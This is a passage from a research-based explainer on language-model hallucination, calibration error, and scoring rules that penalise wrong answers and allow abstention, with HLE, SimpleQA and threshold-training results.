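Like calibration error for stated confidence, $\delta$ can be zero for a model that is nearly always wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that $\delta = 0$ for a model that gives every text the same probability. No text has a probability above the threshold, so $\mathcal A$ is empty and both probabilities in the definition are zero. Conversely, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large if the training texts usually give an answer.

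The table shows four models that answer birthday questions, assuming that the training data always give the right date and that birthdays are spread evenly over the year.

| Model | δ | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the training distribution exactly | 0% | 0% |
| Gives all 365 dates and "I don't know" equal probability | 0% | 99.5% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 100% | 0% |
| Always says "1 January" | 99.7% | 99.7% |

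The first model can't be built in practice because it would need an enormous amount of training data. The last one shows that a large $\delta$ doesn't make a model truthful. In the bound, $\delta$ only lowers the minimum error rate, and a model can make far more errors than that.

Hallucination isn't inevitable for language models in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of the training text.

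### Should an aligned model be poorly calibrated?

In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues expect aligned models, those trained further to behave as people want, to be poorly calibrated. This makes sense when calibration error is measured by $\delta$. Suppose a model knows 80% of the birthdays in the example above and says "I don't know" to the rest. Because the training texts always give a date, the model's abstentions give it a $\delta$ of 20%. That is just enough to bring the lower bound on the error rate below zero.

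The remark does not imply that a model should misreport its confidence. All the dates this model gives are right, so if it states 100% confidence in each one, the calibration error of its stated confidence is zero. A developer can want a large $\delta$ and a small calibration error in the same model.

Both theoretical papers reprint a pair of graphs from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The graphs compare the probability the model gave to the options A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice test with how often those options were right. The two agreed closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, in which further training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

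The graphs are weak evidence for that trade-off. They show calibration but not hallucination rates, and Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on a multiple-choice test is different from the kind they study. The graphs also use the model's internal probabilities rather than its stated confidence. For multiple-choice questions with one right option and no way to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound with no calibration term. In their example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence about a man. The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it will be wrong at least half the time, whatever its calibration.

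Later research supports the claim that reinforcement learning can damage calibration, but not the claim that hallucination must fall in return. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory of why base models can be calibrated about the meanings of their answers as well as about individual words. The theory requires that a model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. It gives no reason to expect such calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), earlier experiments found that rewarding models only for correctness worsens calibration and increases hallucination.

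### Adding miscalibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between hallucination, miscalibration and facts seen only once in training, using models small enough to control. Their simplest were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 movie facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied how often facts were repeated to control the share that appeared once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

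A rate of 50% when every fact appears once is well below 100%, but it doesn't contradict the bound, because miscalibration rose as well.

Counting a small subset of the training facts twice deliberately miscalibrated the bigram models by making them assign those facts higher probabilities. With a smaller training set of 5,000 facts, doing this for 312 of them, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every fact twice has no effect, because the probabilities return to their original values.

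Miao and Kearns ran a similar experiment on four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, using invented biographies. In one test with T5-small, about 28% of the facts appeared only once in the training data. For the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model was about as accurate as before the change when asked for particular facts, but its accuracy would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

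Repeating examples helped the T5 models only at the end of training. The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, hallucinated 8–10% less when the repetition came at the start and hallucinated more when it came at the end. Repeating examples at both stages had little effect on any of the four models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, so it could make fewer errors partly because it says a narrower range of things.

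Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, repeated the bigram experiment with invented facts about people, foods and places. They made 2,000 of 25,000 possible statements true and trained each model on 200 samples. Repeating facts reduced hallucination only modestly, and more repetition did not always reduce it further. They also added random noise to the models' counts, as differential privacy does to keep individual training examples from being recovered. Like repetition, the noise made the models miscalibrated, but it increased hallucination, and more noise increased it further.

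Repetition moves probability towards facts from the training data, which are true in these experiments, while noise can move it towards combinations that never occurred. Ramesh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, after further training on new Wikipedia articles. On AI topics, the relevant article supported 37.7% of the model's claims when it was trained without noise, compared with 31.6% at the highest noise level tested. The noise spread the model's probability over more words. In a separate experiment, however, it also kept a smaller model from learning facts at all, so miscalibration may be only part of the cause.

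## Calibration error and false answers in tested models

Models A and B are imaginary, so they cannot show how often calibration error and false answers diverge in real models. In April 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI examined a possible case of this in OpenAI's newly released o3 and o4-mini. Both had much lower calibration errors on HLE than earlier models, and the researchers wanted to know whether the new models really were better at judging their own answers.

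### o3 and random confidence

They compared each model's calibration error with the error it would have had if its percentages had been random numbers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
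| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Three of the models did much worse than random numbers. o3 did two points better, which was not a significant difference.

Random numbers do well here because their average is only 50%. If confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, accuracy is about the same in every bin, and the gap at confidence $c$ is $c - a$. Squaring the gaps and averaging them gives

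$$\mathrm{RMS}^2 \approx (\bar c - a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c).$$

Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. With o3's accuracy, that makes

$$\mathrm{RMS} \approx \sqrt{(0.5 - 0.203)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 41\%.$$

The published baselines are four to six points lower than the values this formula gives, which is another sign that HLE's scoring differs from the textbook method. Comparing a model with its own baseline should still be valid if Han and colleagues calculated both the same way.

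On an exam with such low accuracy, a model can therefore reduce its calibration error by reporting lower percentages, even arbitrary ones. This seems to have happened with o3. When Han and colleagues sorted its answers into ten bins and plotted the accuracy of each, they saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy. Such a flat graph corresponds to an AUROC near 0.5.

o3 did give fewer false answers on HLE than o1, at most 80% compared with 92%. Both measures improved, but calibration error fell by 49 points and false answers by about 12.

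### Underconfidence on easy arithmetic

Han and colleagues then tested whether o3 was less confident on all kinds of questions. On GSM8K's simple maths problems, a model that is nearly always right should also be nearly always confident.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
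| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |
| o3, changed prompt | 96.9% | 90% | 9% |

o3 is a mild real case of Model B. Only 3.3% of its answers were false, but a ranking by calibration error would put it last for doubting answers that were right.

The model's average confidence was only about 13 points below its accuracy, so most of the 24% calibration error came from how unevenly its confidence varied across answers. It gave some answers less than 50% confidence, though nearly all its answers were right. Han and colleagues looked for a pattern in these low percentages and found none.

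They then changed the prompt slightly, asking the models to explain their confidence scores as well as their answers. o3 did not give the requested explanation, but it stopped giving confidence scores below 50%. Its calibration error fell by 15 points, while its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. The calibration errors of the other three models stayed the same.

The results for o3 are also hard to reconcile with the idea that calibration error tracks false answers. With the original prompt, its calibration error was 24% on GSM8K and 34% on HLE. Its share of false answers was about 3% on GSM8K and up to 80% on HLE.

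The confidence percentages still carried some information, because the models reported more doubt on HLE than on the easier GSM8K. Average confidence fell by 29 points for o3, 22 for o4-mini and 7 for o1, though accuracy fell much more, by between 76 and 88 points. However, it is easier for a model to report more doubt about a hard test than to identify which of its answers are wrong.

### False answers about people

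In the same month, OpenAI (2025) published false-answer rates for o1, o3 and o4-mini in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The rates come from PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions on many subjects.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE: calibration error | 83% | 34% | 57% |
| PersonQA: right answers | 47% | 59% | 36% |
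| PersonQA: false answers | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: right answers | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: false answers | 44% | 51% | 79% |

o1 had by far the highest calibration error on HLE and the fewest false answers on both of OpenAI's tests. On PersonQA, o3 gave about twice as many false answers as o1.

OpenAI says that o3 gives more right answers and more false ones than o1 because it makes more claims overall. The PersonQA results are consistent with this. If both rates are shares of all questions, as the SimpleQA totals suggest, o1 gave neither a right nor a false answer to 37% of the questions, compared with 8% for o3. But abstention cannot be the whole explanation, because when o1 did answer, it was wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 36% for o3 and 57% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's result to its smaller size, which leaves it with less world knowledge, and calls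 for more research into the difference between o1 and o3.

The results come from different tasks, since HLE consists of expert questions, many of which require long reasoning, and gives no credit for abstaining, while PersonQA mostly tests memory. OpenAI did not report stated confidence on either of its tests, so these figures cannot establish whether calibration error on PersonQA would have ranked the models correctly. The o1 versions may also differ, since OpenAI used the latest one and Han and colleagues used the one from December 2024. The comparison is an example of how HLE's calibration error can mislead someone who wants to predict false answers elsewhere, but three models are too few to show how often that happens.

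### The HLE leaderboard in late 2026

HLE itself allows a larger comparison. In late November 2026, the leaderboard of Phan and colleagues listed calibration errors for 53 models. If every response that wasn't right was a false answer, a model's false-answer rate is 100% minus its accuracy. Calibration error and the false-answer rate are then measured on the same questions.

Across the whole leaderboard, models that give more false answers tend to have higher calibration error. The 12 most accurate of these models average 40% accuracy and 45% calibration error, while the 12 least accurate average 5% and 82%. In all 144 possible pairs of one model from each group, the model with more false answers also has the higher calibration error.

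Among the 12 best models, calibration error is little better than chance at predicting which of two models gives more false answers. Of the 66 possible pairs, the model with more false answers has the higher calibration error in 35 and the lower in 30, and one pair is tied. The exact count isn't important, because some pairs differ in accuracy by less than the margin of error, which is about two points for each model.

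The agreement between calibration error and false answers across the whole leaderboard is also less informative than it looks, largely because accuracy is part of the calculation of calibration error. Between the bottom 12 models and the top 12, accuracy rises by 35 points and calibration error falls by 38, which is roughly what would happen if accuracy improved while reported confidence stayed the same.

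The same pattern appears within model families. *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, on systems-analysis.ru, reproduces the mid-2026 leaderboard for text questions. Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. This estimate is too high if the model's confidence varies a lot.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 22.1% | 72% | 94% |
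| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.7% | 57% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47.3% | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 50% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.5% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | 42% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.3% | 55% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 46% | 82% |

The calibration error of Google's models fell by 22 points over three versions, but the sum of their accuracy and calibration error hardly changed, so they seem to have become more accurate without becoming more cautious. OpenAI's models have lower calibration errors than Google's because they report lower confidence. GPT-5.2 has a lower calibration error than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview even though it gets 72% of the questions wrong, compared with 53% for Gemini.

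An update can also reduce a model's false answers while raising its calibration error. On the text questions of the finished exam, the original DeepSeek R1 had an accuracy of 8.5% and a calibration error of 73%. The May 2025 version had an accuracy of 14.0% and a calibration error of 78%, according to a table of results from Phan and colleagues. The higher calibration error suggests that the model's confidence rose faster than its accuracy.

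At an accuracy of about 50%, Han and colleagues' baseline of random percentages would give a calibration error of roughly 29%, or a little less with HLE's own scoring. The most accurate model on the November leaderboard, at 54.8%, has a calibration error of 39%. GPT-5.4 Pro has 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 51%. Only one model clearly beats the baseline, with a calibration error of 20% at an accuracy of 46.5%. This doesn't prove that the model's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, since reporting something near 50% most of the time could produce the same result.

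### Calibration error and discrimination in the same models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* reports AUROCs, which measure discrimination, for three of these models. GPT-5.4 has the lowest HLE calibration error of the three, at 42%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50%. But on MMLU, GPT-5.4 had the lowest AUROC and Claude the highest. Gemini gave the fewest false answers on HLE, despite having the highest calibration error of the three.

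MMLU is much easier than HLE, and a model's settings may have differed between the two tests, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Yona et al. cite three studies (Savage et al., Tao et al. and Taubenfeld et al.) that found only a weak correlation between calibration and discrimination for many confidence measures.

These differences matter when someone uses calibration error to rank models for safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a Risk Index that averages six tests, including miscalibration on HLE. The newsletter describes this test as a measure of overconfidence, which is more accurate than calling it a measure of hallucination. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at the time, 33.6 on a scale where lower is safer. If its calibration error of about 55% entered that average unchanged, reporting 26% confidence in every answer would have lowered its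 index by about nine points without correcting any answers.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. Yona and colleagues cite two studies, by Podolak and Verma and by Yoon and colleagues, in which such models expressed their confidence better. They also cite three studies in which extended reasoning increased hallucination, and work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which it made models worse at abstaining. Yona and colleagues argue that because training rewards a model for reaching an answer, more reasoning helps a model that cannot tell truth from error to justify a false answer instead of abstaining.

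If both findings hold for the same models, reasoning improves their calibration but also increases their false answers. However, the evidence comes from separate studies that used different models and questions. The OpenAI results don't settle this either, because o1, o3 and o4-mini are all reasoning models.

In a training experiment by Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell sharply while the share of false answers barely changed. This is still the cleanest evidence that the two measures can change separately. The model was small, but the comparison doesn't depend on differences between companies, prompts or tests.

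### Refusals and mixed scores

The newest models are also harder to compare because a score may include answers from more than one model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the exam. Anthropic's safety filters had flagged those questions, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The 53% accuracy is therefore a combined result for both models, as would be any calibration error calculated from the same responses.

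Leaving the refusals in would distort the results in a different way, because HLE's scoring can count a refusal as a confident mistake. A safety filter would then make the model look more overconfident, even though the model had not answered the questions.

Artificial Analysis measures hallucination more directly with a separate test of factual knowledge, on which a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. In November 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate (4%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%) but was not among those three. HLE's calibration error could not replace such a ranking, even for the same models, because HLE does not distinguish between withholding a false answer and giving one.

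## Scores that charge for wrong answers and allow abstention

HLE's difficulty with refusals is one of several failures that a measure of hallucination would have to avoid. The earlier examples suggest five requirements.

1. The score should depend on what the model asserts. Model A, which gives only false answers, should not get a perfect score just because it reports 0% confidence in them.
2. Right answers, false answers and abstentions should count separately. HLE's two published scores can be identical for a model that is always wrong and one that always declines to answer.
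3. Changing only the percentage beside an answer should leave the score as it was. Anyone who thinks a warning makes a false answer less serious can drop this requirement, but then has to specify which warnings count.
4. A model that refuses every question should not get the top score. The false-answer rate alone fails here, because it is zero for such a model.
5. The price of an error should be explicit. Model D withheld 34 false answers at the cost of 6 right ones, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

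A score that charges for false answers and lets the model abstain can meet all five.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Let $R$ be the finite set of plausible responses to a question, some of which are abstentions. A grader $g$ gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The model doesn't know which response will earn the point, so its beliefs amount to probabilities over the possible graders. Since every possible grader gives the point to some response,

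$$\sum_{r\in R}\Pr[g(r)=1]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{some } r \text{ has } g(r)=1]=1 .$$

A finite sum of at least 1 must contain a positive term. Abstentions never receive the point, so that term belongs to an answer. The expected score of this answer is above zero, which is higher than the expected score of exactly zero for abstaining.

Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing produces about 997 false answers and 3 right ones, which is still higher accuracy than answering "I don't know" every time.

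The proof assumes that an abstention is never the right answer, so it doesn't apply to tests such as the Bias Benchmark for QA, where "I don't know" is the official answer to many questions. It also covers only incentives, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these affect real models because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and models.

Partial credit for admitting uncertainty may not be enough to discourage guessing. WildBench, the only benchmark in their review that gave any such credit, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A model could therefore score higher by guessing than by admitting uncertainty.

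### The penalty rule

Now let a right answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let a false answer cost $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)\,p - L ,$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. Call this threshold $t$. Solving for the penalty gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right | Better choice |
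|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

The idea is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems.

Other point values can create the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues mostly give 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a false answer, because this makes the incentive easier to see. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) multiply the penalty score by $1-t$, so a right answer earns $1-t$ and a false one loses $t$. This keeps the scores between −1 and 1 without changing when a model should answer.

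The penalty score ranks the earlier counterexamples sensibly. Model B, which is always right, gets 1 point per question. A model that always outputs "I don't know" gets 0, and Model A gets $-L$. The calculation doesn't use the confidence percentages of A and B.

The score also distinguishes the two calibrated models, C and D. C has 60% confidence in all 100 answers. D has 90% confidence in 60 answers, 54 of which are right, and 15% in the rest. If both models answer only when their confidence is at or above the threshold, they get the following average scores.

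| Penalty | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Model D does better at the first two penalties because its confidence helps it choose which questions to answer, while Model C can only answer everything or nothing. At a penalty of 3, Model C would score −0.60 if it answered every question despite the rule.

A model's total score is above zero only if it is right on more than a fraction $t$ of the questions it answers. Always abstaining, which scores zero, is therefore a useful baseline, and a model that scores below it has answered too often given the stated penalty.

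### Stating the rule in the question

Exams have long penalized wrong answers, and students know the penalties in advance. Benchmarks for language models have usually applied penalties only during scoring, so the model cannot take them into account. A model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure would do well with a penalty of 1 and badly with a penalty of 3, but the question does not state which penalty applies.

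Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For a penalty of 1, their example wording ends with "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". For a penalty of 0, the question tells the model to make its best guess. A cautious model can then show how much it knows by guessing when wrong answers aren't penalized, and can still abstain when they are.

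The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. An open rubric doesn't determine the right penalty, but it states the penalty it uses and applies it to every model.

They also want to apply open rubrics to existing benchmarks instead of adding another hallucination test. Kalai and colleagues argued in their earlier paper that a few tests that reward honesty about uncertainty cannot outweigh the many that penalise it. HLE could use open rubrics without new questions, though it would need a way to record abstentions.

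### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested the incentives on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, already separates correct answers, incorrect answers and questions not attempted, but many developers report only accuracy.

They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a simple check against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it says "I don't know". The table shows the average score without the check and then with it.

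| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

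The first column of scores is ordinary accuracy. The check lowers it for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of questions answered falsely. For GPT-5, the check cut that share from about 44% to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

A penalty of 1 was enough to reverse that result, even when the models weren't told about it. Without the check, every model scored higher at that penalty when told the rule, by between 0.03 for Gemini and 0.20 for Grok, so the models evidently used some of the information.

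The small gains in the third column of scores, where the penalty is 0, come from a different procedure. The instructions there tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. Allowing this switch is partly the point of an open rubric, since a model can only change procedures if it knows the scoring rule. But the gains don't show that abstaining on inconsistent answers doesn't reduce accuracy.

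At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one, so the models did respond to the rule. But at a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were right, although the rule was to answer only when more than 90% confident.

The models ran at default settings on one set of short factual questions, so the table does not rank them fairly. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes one of the models.

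### Behavioural calibration

An open rubric still requires one part of calibration, because a model that follows the rule has to abstain when its chance of being right is below the threshold. The model doesn't have to give a percentage. Checking whether it abstains when it should is a test of behavioural calibration, an idea that Wu and colleagues take from Kalai and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues set four objectives. One model should adjust to any threshold without retraining. When the threshold is zero, it should be as accurate as a model with ordinary training. False answers should become rarer as the threshold rises. Finally, at every threshold $t$,

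$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) > t, \qquad \Pr(\text{would have been right} \mid \text{abstained}) < t .$$

The left condition detects models that answer too often, and the right condition detects models that abstain too often. Model A fails the left condition at any threshold above zero because it gives false answers to which it assigns 0% confidence. A model that always abstains fails the right condition at low thresholds, unless it could answer almost no questions correctly.

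However, Model C passes because it answers everything when the threshold is below 60% and nothing when it is above 60%, which is the best it can do. Behavioural calibration, like ordinary calibration, therefore doesn't require a model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The penalty score does reward that ability, so it should appear alongside any test of whether abstention follows the threshold.

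Wu and colleagues' derivation of a confidence reward from users with different thresholds also works when some thresholds count more than others. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives each threshold a weight $w(t)$ and adds up the penalty scores, with an answer withheld wherever the threshold exceeds its confidence $c$. The rewards are

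$$\text{right: } \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{false: } -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt .$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{p-t}{1-t}\,dt .$$

With positive weights, the integrand is positive for thresholds below $p$ and negative above it, so the model maximizes its expected score by reporting $c = p$. The weights $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ give $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the reward Damani and colleagues used.

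That reward gives Models A and B the same total. An open-rubric test avoids the tie by scoring what the model actually gives the user.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The four models in the *Nature* experiment mostly abstained more when the threshold rose. Other tests found much weaker responses.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose points for each wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models' abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty rose, even on HLE, where they got most questions wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

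The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. Scores on HLE improved for all ten models, so the stated confidences contained information that the models had not used. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for penalty size. None of the ten reached zero, however, so always abstaining would still have scored higher than every model.

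Moon's experiments show that a high abstention rate can easily mislead. He tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

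Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model whose beliefs stay the same should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, models were inconsistent in this way on up to 40% of questions. They did little better when Moon told them the chance that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

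The balance between the penalty for false answers and the reward for abstaining also matters. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a false one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above a 70% chance of being right. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves that threshold to 99.4%, yet the share of false answers among those the model gave stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered that share to 29%. Abstaining then earned more than a right answer, so the model should never have answered. It was reacting to the size of the reward without working out the best policy.

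This sensitivity to rewards might help explain why Kalai and colleagues, who offered credit for abstaining, found a stronger response than Wang and colleagues, who varied a penalty. It can't be the full explanation, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar results in a small test with penalties, and the size of the abstention credit made no difference to Moon's models. The models in the *Nature* experiment were also larger and more capable than most of those in the other two studies.

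A model that responds weakly to a threshold may still use its confidence to decide when to abstain. It can decline the questions it is least sure of, but decline too many or too few. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict when each of four models would abstain, even after controlling for a second measure of confidence.

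Zong and colleagues measure whether a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong. After each abstention, they make the model give its best guess. They then subtract the share of right answers that the model withheld from the share of wrong answers that it withheld. The score is 1 for perfect abstention and about 0 for random abstention.

When GPT-5 mini was simply allowed to say "I don't know", it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones, for a result of 0.35. When it was told the payoffs, asked for its confidence and given a short list of principles such as telling the truth, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, for a result of 0.44. The effect of permission alone varied greatly between models. With only that permission, the small model Llama-3-8B answered just 0.2% of the questions.

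### Training models to follow the threshold

Wu and colleagues first picked a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and rewarded the model using the matching penalty rule. This failed, as the trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at zero. They concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy, and trained the model's stated confidence instead. Mohamadi and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a single model may lack the capacity to adapt to every penalty.

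*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model respond to the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses are false and four are abstentions. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are −1 and 0; at 90%, they are −9 and 0. GRPO converts both pairs to −1 and +1, so the model receives the same signal even though the penalty for a false answer is nine times as large at 90%.

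After the division, the size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, false answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues therefore removed the division. To stop the largest penalties from dominating the training, they multiplied all rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raised $b$ from 0 to 1. This factor doesn't affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it scales the reward for every outcome equally.

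The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, then responded to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, raising it from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the remaining answers from about 68% to 81%. This is the best evidence so far that a single model can learn to follow stated thresholds, although 81% is still short of the required 90%.

Moon's attempt shows how fragile such training can be. He trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At the 75% threshold, it answered 1% of questions, and adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to more than 93%.

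Another approach leaves the model unchanged and decides separately which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-14B to judge whether an answer was right, and released an answer only when that version's recalibrated estimate exceeded the threshold. On TriviaQA, at thresholds of 65% and 85%, this filter released answers to 31% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were false. A filter based on the original model's judgement released answers to 20%, and 23% of those were false. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so better discrimination led to a better score, as the comparison of Models C and D would suggest.

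The improvement only partly carried over to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where the new selector scored higher than the old filter but still averaged below zero. Moon found a similar problem with a filter recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 75%, the filter did worse than always abstaining.

### Objections to open rubrics

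People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before answering, and Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary questions without such a rule are closer to real use. Scores at several penalties show whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, but a model could learn to abstain only when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing otherwise. Moon found that small changes in wording had large effects, which makes this a serious concern. A test without a stated rule would still be needed to find out how the model behaves by default.

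Wrong answers to the same question can also differ in how much harm they do. If an elevator can carry 800 kilograms, an answer of 1,000 is more dangerous than an answer of 600, but a single penalty deducts the same amount for both. A benchmark could set a different penalty for each kind of error and explain the penalties in an open rubric. Someone would then have to judge how bad each error is, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. A single penalty avoids the need to make this judgement for thousands of questions, but the total score is then a poor measure of how much harm the errors would do.

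The division into right, false and abstaining leaves out hedged answers, which Yona and colleagues would not count as hallucinations if the hedge is suitable. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" costs the full penalty if the year is wrong. A fourth category could fix this. Suppose the penalty for a plain false answer is 3, while a hedged answer earns half a point if it is right and loses half a point if it is false. The expected scores are then

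$$\text{plain: } 4p - 3, \qquad \text{hedged: } p - 0.5, \qquad \text{abstaining: } 0 .$$

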